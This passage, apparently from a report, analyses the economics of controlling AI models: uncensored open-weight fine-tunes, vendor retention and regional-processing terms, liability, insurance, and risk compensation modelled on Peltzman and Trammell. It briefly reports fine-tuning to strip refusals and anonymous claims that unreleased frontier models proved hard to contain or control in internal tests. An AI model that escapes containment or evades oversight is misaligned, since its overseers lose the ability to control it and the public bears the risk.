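Some people want the weights so they can remove a vendor's safeguards. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, written between March 2023 and January 2025, and closely analysed 134 of them with their comments. Privacy and reliability were common motives, and one member who used a model in therapy ran it locally to protect patients. Others objected to the "paternalistic" safety filters of closed models, and one compared a filtered model to a dull knife.

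These members wanted to set their own safety standards. Many used "uncensored" models, which are fine-tuned to refuse less, for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play. They thought the risk of misuse was low, arguing that bad actors would exist with or without open models. Most of these uses threaten nobody, but a model without refusals also won't refuse someone who wants to misuse it.

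Removing refusals gives an organisation only part of the control it needs over a model's behaviour. The model obeys its users more often, but it can still follow a planted instruction or invent a fact, and the organisation loses a check on users it may not trust. A novelist working alone can reasonably accept that, but a bank that opens the same model to thousands of customers would need to replace the missing safeguards with its own.

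The forum's members are mostly enthusiasts, so they do not represent organisations such as hospitals or banks. One researcher coded all their posts, and the data stops before most companies began using agents. Organisations sometimes want a more obedient model too, as Hugging Face's responders and the Pentagon did when they ran into vendors' restrictions. A more obedient model helped Hugging Face defend a system, but the Pentagon's vendor thought its restrictions kept the use safe.

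## How sellers, insurers and courts affect the price of control

Organisations that want more control over a hosted model can ask the vendor for better terms. In the summer of 2026, companies in regulated industries did so with some success.

In June Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention rule with Claude Fable 5 that overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own use of the model and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt it. On 19 August OpenAI committed to keeping zero data retention available for its strongest models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Two weeks later, after talking to more than 100 business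 customers, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported that the system is still a public beta. Willing's headline is overstated, because the 30-day rule is still the default.

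Both vendors' systems put a copy of each conversation in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems then search many conversations for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as a thief with a stolen password building an attack in small steps. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to show them the text.

Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Ten billion tokens is roughly 40 gigabytes of text, which costs about a dollar a month to store at Amazon's standard rate, before fees for reading and transferring it. In June, Anthropic customers who wanted zero retention had to use an older, less capable Claude instead of Fable. By November,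 customers in the scheme no longer had to give up that capability, and needed only to pay for storage and spend some engineering time.

### What each product protects

Vendors sell several other kinds of control along with a strong model.

| Product | What it secures | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No data retention | The vendor has no stored copy to leak or hand over later | The text during processing, and features that need storage |
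| Regional processing | The model runs in the named region | Account and usage data, and anything the vendor's home government can demand |
| Customer-held keys | The customer can make stored text unreadable | The text during processing |
| Private instance | Other customers don't share the computing capacity | The text, to whoever operates the instance |
| Sovereign cloud | A local company or local staff run the service | Dependence on foreign software and updates |
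| Closed model on the customer's premises | The text stays in the building | Dependence on the vendor for the licence and new versions |
| Confidential computing | The machine's operator can't read the text in memory | Flaws in the chip, and whatever the program itself does with the text |

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI doesn't offer it for stored files, batches of requests or fine-tuning, so if a hospital trains an OpenAI model on its own letters, OpenAI keeps them until the hospital deletes them. Even for ordinary requests, OpenAI may hold an encrypted, partly processed form of the prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. It also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

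OpenAI's regional processing covers the customer's content but not what the company calls system data, which includes billing records, usage statistics and individual user profiles. A court seeking records of which ministry staff used the model, and when, might find them outside the region. In the United States and Europe, another company, Cloudflare, decrypts incoming traffic for OpenAI, though within the region. Anthropic's setting for processing in the United States doesn't cover connected services such as Slack, which may process the text elsewhere.

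The choice of region can also reduce capability. OpenAI's documents list three models that can process text in the United Arab Emirates, the newest from the GPT-5.6 family. GPT-6.1 Sol is available only in the American and European regions. A bank in Abu Dhabi that needs local processing has to accept an older model, a compromise similar to running an open-weight one.

An organisation that holds its own encryption keys can lock its stored data by withdrawing them. OpenAI supports key services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers who use another service must copy their keys to one of those three. A European ministry that uses this protection against OpenAI therefore has to trust another American company with its keys.

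Sovereign clouds put a local operator between the customer and the foreign vendor. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced a service for German public bodies that SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run on Microsoft's technology. The operator can refuse a foreign order, but it still needs Microsoft's updates and OpenAI's models. That dependence hardly matters over a few weeks but becomes serious over a few years.

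A closed model on the customer's own premises comes closest to self-hosting. Google sells Gemini on its Distributed Cloud hardware, which can run in a customer's building with no internet connection. The customer's text then stays in the building, as it does in Bonn, and the model may be much stronger than an open-weight one that fits on similar hardware. But the customer can't copy or inspect the weights, because Google hides them with confidential computing, which it also uses to hide the customer's prompts.

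### The surcharge for regional processing

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 10 per cent surcharge for regional processing with models released since 5 March 2026, and for versions that meet the US government's security requirements for cloud services. Anthropic also charges 10 per cent more to keep processing in the United States. For Claude Mythos 5.1, this raises the price per million tokens from $10 to $11 for input and from $50 to $55 for output.

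When a company can buy regional processing for a 10 per cent surcharge, its choice shows whether it values that processing at 10 per cent of its bill or more. On a bill the size of Pegatron's, $8,785 for 28 days, the surcharge would be about $880. Self-hosting on reserved hardware cost Pegatron $4,277 more than Claude. A buyer that cares only about which country the processing happens in would therefore spend much less by paying the surcharge than by self-hosting.

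The surcharge is a poor measure of how much buyers value privacy in general. Part of it presumably reflects the vendor's costs, since a vendor that can send each request to any idle data centre needs less spare capacity than one that must keep some for each region. The surcharge also rises in proportion to the model's price. Keeping a patient's file in the region costs ten times as much on a model that is ten times as expensive, even though the file is equally sensitive. The cost of reserving expensive hardware explains this more easily than the value of privacy does.

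Some customers would pay more than 10 per cent but can't buy what they want. Anthropic's own platform doesn't offer European processing, so a German firm that wants it has to go through one of the cloud companies, which set their own regional prices. OpenAI offers regions outside the United States only to customers it has approved for its retention controls.

### Meta's discount for customers' data

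Meta charges customers for a different kind of control, over whether it can train on their text. Its guide for developers, *Models*, lists Muse Spark 1.2 on a standard tier, which rules out training, and on a discounted "contributor" tier, which allows it. Willison notes that the standard tier costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while the contributor tier costs $0.10 and $0.20. With three input tokens for every output token, the standard tier costs 16 times as much.

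The price difference is tiny for a single document. A patient's file of 20,000 tokens and a 500-token summary would cost about 2.7 cents on the standard tier and 0.2 cents on the other. A hospital's choice of the standard tier therefore reveals little about how much it values keeping a file out of Meta's training data, because doing so adds only 2.5 cents. For a startup whose agents read billions of tokens of ordinary code, the same choice could decide whether the product makes money.

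The discount reflects more than the price of privacy. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* reports that for the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, the contributor tier allows 100 requests a minute and the standard tier 3,000. Meta also presents the contributor tier as a way to attract developers who are still experimenting, so part of the discount is marketing. Buyers may also underestimate how much data they are giving Meta. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* warns that a coding agent can read neighbouring folders and the output of other programs.

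There is little experimental evidence on what businesses would pay for privacy or local hosting. The best-known experiments tested consumers. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers in a mall either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card linked to their names, then offered to swap it for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, giving up the extra $2. Only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

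Purchasing departments may be less easily swayed than shoppers, but they too compare offers with what they already have. A hospital with its own server might demand a large discount before sending files to a vendor, while a similar hospital that already rents a hosted model might refuse to pay a small premium to keep its files in-house. If so, there is no single price that hospitals will pay for control, and a vendor's default settings will influence what customers choose.

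### Why sellers release open weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one ran on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and came close to OpenAI's hosted o4-mini on reasoning tests. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it did not release.

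Giving a model away costs the seller only the sales it would otherwise have made. A hospital that will not send patients' files to a vendor would not have bought o4-mini, so OpenAI loses nothing if that hospital downloads gpt-oss. OpenAI may even gain, because the hospital's programmers learn to use its formats instead of Alibaba's and may rent a stronger OpenAI model for work that isn't confidential. Giving a model away stops making sense if too many paying customers switch to it, so the seller has a reason to keep its best model closed.

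Meta has followed the same pattern. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, though it had previously let anyone download its models (Fortune, 2026). In October it released the weights of a version named Muse Spark Open. By then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

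Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Meta released the model to give people the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Meta also has a commercial motive, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Cheap models lower the cost for others to build things that people use on Meta's platforms, and they reduce what Meta's rivals can earn from selling models. Meta hasn't given up all revenue from the model, since its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use it for free.

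Once weights are public, any host can sell the model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Meta named seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of release. This puts a ceiling on what the vendor of a better closed model can charge. With *o* for the open model at a third-party host, *h* for the closed one and *k* for the switching cost per task, the customer stays only while

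*c*ₕ ≤ *c*ₒ + *v*(*q*ₕ − *q*ₒ) + (*r*ₒ − *r*ₕ) + *k*

In the earlier example of a $20 summary, the open model got 85 per cent right at $0.20 per summary and the closed one got 90 per cent right. If the risks are equal and switching is free, the closed vendor can charge up to $1.20 per summary. If a better open model gets 88 per cent right at the same price, that maximum falls to $0.60. For the $1,000 software change, where the open model succeeded 17 per cent of the time and the closed one 50 per cent, the closed vendor could charge up to $340 per attempt. Open weights therefore limit prices much more on routine work than on hard work, and they pose little threat to a vendor that stays well ahead on hard tasks.

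Competition between closed vendors also limits prices, so a fall in the price of Claude or GPT doesn't prove that open-weight models caused it. The limit that open-weight models put on prices also depends on sellers continuing to release good ones. A company that releases the weights of its second-best model to win customers may stop doing so once it has them.

### Promises that buyers can't check

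A customer who pays for zero retention can't inspect the vendor's data centre to check whether anyone has kept a copy. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how a market can shrink when buyers can't judge quality. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw their cars. This lowers the average quality, and so the price, which drives out more good cars until few remain on sale.

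Suppose real deletion is worth $10,000 a year to a customer and costs an honest vendor $6,000 to provide, but some vendors only pretend to delete. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $10,000 times the share of vendors who are honest, so honest vendors cover their costs only if that share is at least 60 per cent. If only half are honest, customers offer $5,000, honest vendors stop providing deletion, and customers who learn this offer nothing. A deal at $8,000 would have benefited both the customer and an honest vendor, but it doesn't happen because the customer can't tell which vendors are honest.

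The market for AI models hasn't collapsed in this way. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that keep such markets working. A vendor with billions of dollars of business contracts would lose far more if it were caught lying about deletion than it would save by lying, while a small host has less to lose. This difference may partly explain why the executives in the a16z survey became more comfortable with models hosted by the big laboratories, and why cheap hosts of open-weight models, even honest ones, have trouble winning cautious customers.

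A court can also force a seller to break a promise it made in good faith. In May 2025, in a copyright case that newspapers had brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered many API customers who had expected their logs to disappear after 30 days, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs lasted until that September. Customers with zero retention were unaffected, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A promise never to store text therefore protects a law firm better than a promise to delete it.

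Audits and certificates reduce uncertainty about vendors, but they are better at ruling out careless vendors than at catching dishonest ones. In a SOC 2 audit, which is common in America, an accounting firm examines a vendor's security controls and, in the fuller version, tests over several months whether staff followed them. Certification under ISO 27001, an international standard, means that a company has a working system for managing security. Auditors look at samples and procedures, so they can confirm that a deletion program exists and ran on the days they checked, but they can't prove that no other copy of the data exists. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor.

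When conversation logs are stored in the customer's own cloud account, the customer can check the account's access records to see when the vendor's monitoring systems read a conversation. The customer couldn't see this when Anthropic stored the logs. The records don't show whether the vendor made another copy while the model was producing its answer.

Confidential computing can address that gap through *attestation*. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint, and the customer's computer sends the text only if the fingerprint matches the expected one. Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones. It also publishes the server software so that outside researchers can look for code that stores or leaks data.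 Attestation alone proves only that the vendor is running the program it said it would run, so without published software the customer still has to trust that program.

The chip itself can also be attacked. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys from current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not the data centre's operator, the party confidential computing is meant to exclude. Attestation still makes secret copying harder and riskier for a large vendor, but a ministry worried that a foreign government could compel the operator should be more cautious about relying on attestation.

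### Who pays when a model fails

When a model makes a mistake, the organisation using it is usually the first to pay. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The same reasoning would have applied if the airline had run the model on its own server.

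Vendors take back some of the risk through *indemnities*, promises to cover a customer's losses from certain claims. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, as long as the customer meets conditions such as leaving the safety filters on. Open licences offer nothing similar. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, disclaims all warranties and nearly all liability. Customers can still get both control and indemnity in some cases, as IBM offers copyright protection for its open-weight Granite models to customers who use them through its platform.

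A copyright indemnity lowers *r*ₕ, the expected loss with the hosted model, but often only slightly. If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of facing a $2 million claim, the indemnity is worth about $2,000 a year to it. That amount should seldom decide where the company runs its model.

These indemnities mostly don't cover the losses that make organisations want control. Standard contracts commonly cap a vendor's liability for other failures at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that spends $100,000 a year and loses $5 million in a leak caused by the vendor could recover at most 2 per cent of its loss. Large customers can negotiate higher caps for leaks, but a small clinic has to accept the standard terms. A cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent large losses, so customers have to rely more on its concern for its reputation.

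Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. Such exclusions generally depend on whether AI was involved in the loss, so a company loses cover even if it runs a contained model.

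If insurers priced the risk, their discount for containment would be a useful measure of its market value. But they have little data on past losses, and they fear that many customers will claim at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. If the customers all rent the same model and a fault hits them together, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. Self-hosting doesn't solve this problem if the customers all run the same version of Qwen, because they share its weaknesses. Insurers would benefit more if customers used different models than if they hosted the same one themselves.

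A few specialists do sell cover. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for losses when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Self-hosting ought to make that risk easier to insure, because the tested version stays in place until the customer replaces it.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Even a perfectly informed buyer will spend too little on control if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose containment would cost a clinic an extra $2 per patient file and prevent leaks that cause $5 of expected harm per file. If the clinic bears only $1 of that harm and patients bear the rest, the clinic will decline, although containment is worth more than it costs. The clinic would pay for containment if fines or lawsuits made it bear more than 40 per cent of the harm. In general, a buyer that bears a share *b*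 of the harm *H* that control would prevent will pay for control only if it costs less than *bH*.

Containment can also harm outsiders, because a weaker model makes more mistakes. If the clinic's contained model gets five more summaries wrong per hundred, and each mistake costs patients $100 on average, the added harm is $5 per file. That cancels the benefit from fewer leaks, and the clinic has still spent $2. Regulators fine organisations for leaks, but patients may never learn that a bad summary led to worse treatment. A law that raises the penalty for leaks but not for mistakes could therefore push clinics to choose a model that is worse for their patients.

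Legislators are trying to move more of the cost of harm to developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A vendor that expected to pay 50 cents in damages per task would have to raise its price by about that much, so its customers would pay for harm they can now ignore. The vendor would also have a reason to prevent the harm, which it can often do better than its customers can.

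Such a rule is harder to apply to open weights, because a developer can't monitor or repair downloaded copies. If the developer were liable for every copy, it might stop releasing weights, and organisations that need a contained model would have fewer to choose from. If it were liable only for the models it hosts, self-hosting would become cheaper relative to renting, partly because the cost of self-hosting wouldn't include harm to outsiders. Making the organisation that runs the copy liable would avoid both problems, provided it can afford to pay. A small firm whose agent causes $50 million of damage will go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, so it has little reason to guard against losses of that size.

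The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products in general and treats software as one. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data because of a defect can claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. A software company that fine-tunes Qwen and sells the result to hospitals may therefore take on liability for defects in a model that Alibaba trained, and it should include that liability in the cost of having the weights.

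## Whether containment leads organisations to take more risk

Containing a model may lead an organisation to take more risk with it. A hospital that would never send psychiatric notes to a vendor may give them to a model on its own servers. A company may let an agent delete files without asking because the machine is behind a firewall. If containment makes organisations bolder in this way, it reduces their risk by less than its designers expected, and could even increase it. Economists use the term *risk compensation* for taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. They have argued about it for fifty years, mostly using data on drivers.

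### Drivers, cyclists and racing

In the late 1960s the American government made manufacturers fit cars with seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Using yearly figures on road deaths, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the rules had saved no lives overall. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. He thought drivers took more risks because they were less likely to die in a crash.

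David Henderson attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented this result. He writes on Econlib that he once did the reverse, slowing from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 while his daughter took off her seat belt to fetch a book.

Other researchers disputed Peltzman's figures. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined his assumptions, model and data and found the conclusions unwarranted. Robertson argued that data Peltzman had left out showed that the standards reduced deaths, and that evidence on how people drive didn't support his theory. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but a far larger engineering benefit. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer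 data and found little or no compensation.

Seat belt laws allow a better test, because American states adopted them in different years. Belts can't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which would distort a simple comparison of belt use with deaths, so Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, and deaths outside cars didn't rise significantly.

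Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent. Most of their estimates again show no effect on deaths outside cars, but a few do. For example, when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more such deaths. Only about one in eight road deaths in Cohen and Einav's data occurred outside a car, so a small amount of risk compensation would be hard to detect.

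The evidence for compensation is stronger in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, where the same drivers race on the same tracks for years. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) covers races from 1972 to 1993. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the paper found that a 10 per cent improvement in car safety led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving. If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, the improvement still cuts them by about 8 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 1.02). In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel calls this "a win-win situation", because fans enjoy crashes and fewer drivers get hurt.

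Safety rules that protect drivers can put people near the track in more danger. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but it led to more accidents per race and more danger for spectators and pit crews. In Formula One, drivers may even have completely offset the safety gains for a time by taking more risk. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

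Cyclists mostly don't seem to take more risks when they wear helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) found 23 studies on the question. Eighteen didn't support the idea that helmets lead to riskier cycling, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten studies linked helmets with safer cycling, though this may be because careful people are more likely to buy them. A later review, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, concludes that the protection from helmets probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

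Compensation therefore varies a lot between activities. A racing driver who takes a slightly bigger risk may win the race, while a commuter gains a minute or two and a cyclist perhaps less. Organisations that use AI are in some ways like racing drivers, because letting a model do more can be worth a lot of money.

### How a safeguard can make disaster more likely

The economist Philip Trammell has built a small model that shows when compensation should be strong. An actor, such as an AI company, chooses *C*, which measures how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. *S* measures how much safety work other people have already done. Disaster is worth zero, going without the system is worth *k*, and using it without disaster is worth *C* + *k*. The chance of avoiding disaster is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The actor maximises

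*e*^(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*)

At the best choice, a little more capability neither raises nor lowers this value, so its derivative with respect to *C* is zero:

*e*^(−*C*/*S*)[1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0

This gives *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, the actor does best to go without the system. Otherwise, the chance of avoiding disaster is

*e*^(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

If *k* is positive, meaning that life without the system is better than disaster, this chance falls as *S* rises. Safety work reduces the risk that each unit of capability adds, and the actor responds by choosing so much more capability that its total risk goes up. The table uses *k* = 1.

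| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 8, no limit on capability | 7 | 42% | 3.33 |
| 8, capability limited to 3 | 3 | 69% | 2.75 |

Except in the last row, the actor is better off in each row than in the one before, so it isn't making a mistake by knowingly accepting a bigger chance of disaster in return for a more useful system. This would be a private matter if the actor bore all the harm, but patients or the public may bear much of it, as spectators did at NASCAR races.

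The last row shows why the effect often reverses. If there is nothing to gain from capability above 3, extra safety work can only make the system safer. Trammell gives the example of flying. Nobody would have booked a flight on a plane as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements in safety led to more flights and more crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because flying recklessly would have saved passengers little time or money.

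The model isn't a forecast, and Trammell chose its formula for the chance of disaster partly because it is easy to work with. If *k* is zero, the chance of avoiding disaster stays at 37 per cent however much safety work anyone does, and if *k* is negative, safety work helps. He thinks risk compensation is usually only partial in practice, partly because real systems approach the limits of their usefulness and because people take time to respond to a safeguard and get its full benefit until they do.

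### Whether AI companies are holding back

A safeguard can lead a company to build or deploy more capable AI only if fear of disaster was holding it back. If AI companies already build and deploy everything they can, safety work simply makes their systems safer. Trammell thought this was roughly true when he published the model, but expected it to change as AI became more powerful.

Anthropic and OpenAI showed signs of restraint by late 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe these unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, they said, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Staff were debating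 whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But OpenAI had already publicly paused parts of its work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading company had slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI then introduced new safety practices. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that it would soon release Astra broadly, although the model had reached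 the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It would at first limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

The model predicts this order of events, in which fear of harm held a product back, new safeguards arrived and the company went ahead. It doesn't show that the safeguards backfired. The public got a useful AI model that OpenAI might otherwise not have released, and nobody outside the company can say whether the remaining risk was larger or smaller than the risk of releasing nothing. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

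Other evidence suggests that the restraint is weak. Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

Companies may also withhold a model from customers while using it heavily themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but that staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so this doesn't prove that safety concerns kept it off the market. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

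Many organisations that buy AI are holding back. Duke opened Scout widely only after a long security review, and banks and law firms wouldn't adopt Fable while Anthropic insisted on keeping their data. These organisations have plenty of work they would give to AI if they felt protected. The theoretical model therefore predicts a larger response from a cautious hospital that installs its own server than from a startup whose agents can already read all its data.

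### Leaks, errors and the amount of use

An organisation that contains a model can respond by giving it more sensitive data or more freedom to act. Either would count as a higher *C*. Unlike in the simple model, containment protects against some kinds of harm and hardly affects others. For example, a firewall blocks most leaks but does not affect whether a summary leaves out a patient's allergy.

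In this invented example, a hospital uses a hosted model on some of its records and expects to lose $100,000 a year from leaks and $50,000 from the model's errors. It then moves to a contained model that is equally accurate and leaks 90 per cent less.

| Arrangement | Yearly loss from leaks | Yearly loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Contained model, same amount of use | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
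| Contained model, three times as much use | $30,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |

Containment cuts the total loss by 60 per cent if the hospital changes nothing else. But if the hospital uses the model more than 2.5 times as much as before, the total loss is higher than it was with the hosted model. Leaks are still far below their old level, so a manager who tracks only leaks will conclude that containment worked.

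Contained models are often weaker, so a smaller increase in use is enough to cancel the benefit of containment. If the hospital's contained model makes twice as many errors as the hosted one, the total is $110,000 at the old level of use, and using the model 36 per cent more cancels the benefit.

Extra use can be worthwhile even if it causes more harm in total. If the work is worth $200,000 a year at the original level of use, the hospital gains $50,000 after losses with the hosted model, $140,000 with the contained one, and $420,000 if it triples its use of the contained one. It probably bought the server partly so that it could do more work. Henderson similarly argued to Peltzman that if safer cars let people get home sooner, that is also a benefit, which a count of deaths leaves out.

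More use is therefore weak evidence of a problem by itself. Whether it is a problem depends on who is harmed and whether the organisation has estimated the harm correctly. Patients suffer much of the harm from a wrong summary, so the hospital may expand its use of the model further than patients would choose.

Autonomy works in the same way. Suppose a company's agent asks an employee to approve every change to a database, and the employee catches half the harmful changes. If the company contains the agent and stops the checks, twice as many harmful changes get through. Containment makes up for this only if it prevents at least half the harm from these changes. It could if most of the harm came from stolen data, but probably not if it came from wrong prices or deleted orders inside the company's own system.

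### Mistaking custody for good behaviour

Compensation is most dangerous when the organisation thinks a safeguard protects it more than it does. In Trammell's model, an actor with *k* = 1 and *S* = 2 that believes *S* is 4 chooses a capability of 3 and expects a 47 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The real chance is 22 per cent, so its expected value is 0.89, less than the 1.00 it would have got without the system. An actor that judges the safeguard correctly never ends up worse off by its own standards.

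An organisation that runs a model itself may wrongly treat that control as evidence of how the model behaves. It may have good reason to believe that no text leaves its building, but then feel safe in general and stop checking the model's summaries or give an agent wider permissions. Yet tests have found some open-weight models easier to hijack than the best hosted ones.

One experiment suggests that feeling protected can lead people to take more risks, even ones that the safeguard doesn't reduce. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told adults that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. The people in helmets took more risks in a laboratory test in which a helmet gave no protection. This is a single experiment with individuals, and most research on helmets finds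 no such effect on the road, so it is only weak evidence of how a hospital's managers might behave.

Engineering disasters offer closer parallels. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that an organisation gets a false sense of control when it accepts a manufacturer's claim that a component will rarely fail. They cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they ignored or discounted reports of accidents. Their other example is Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had worked well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX had key differences, which Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

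In another of their cases, an American healthcare model harmed patients without controlling any machinery. It chose who would get extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias but hadn't seen that using cost as the measure would cause it. The model would have made the same error on a hospital's own isolated server, and the hospital would have had one less reason to look for it.

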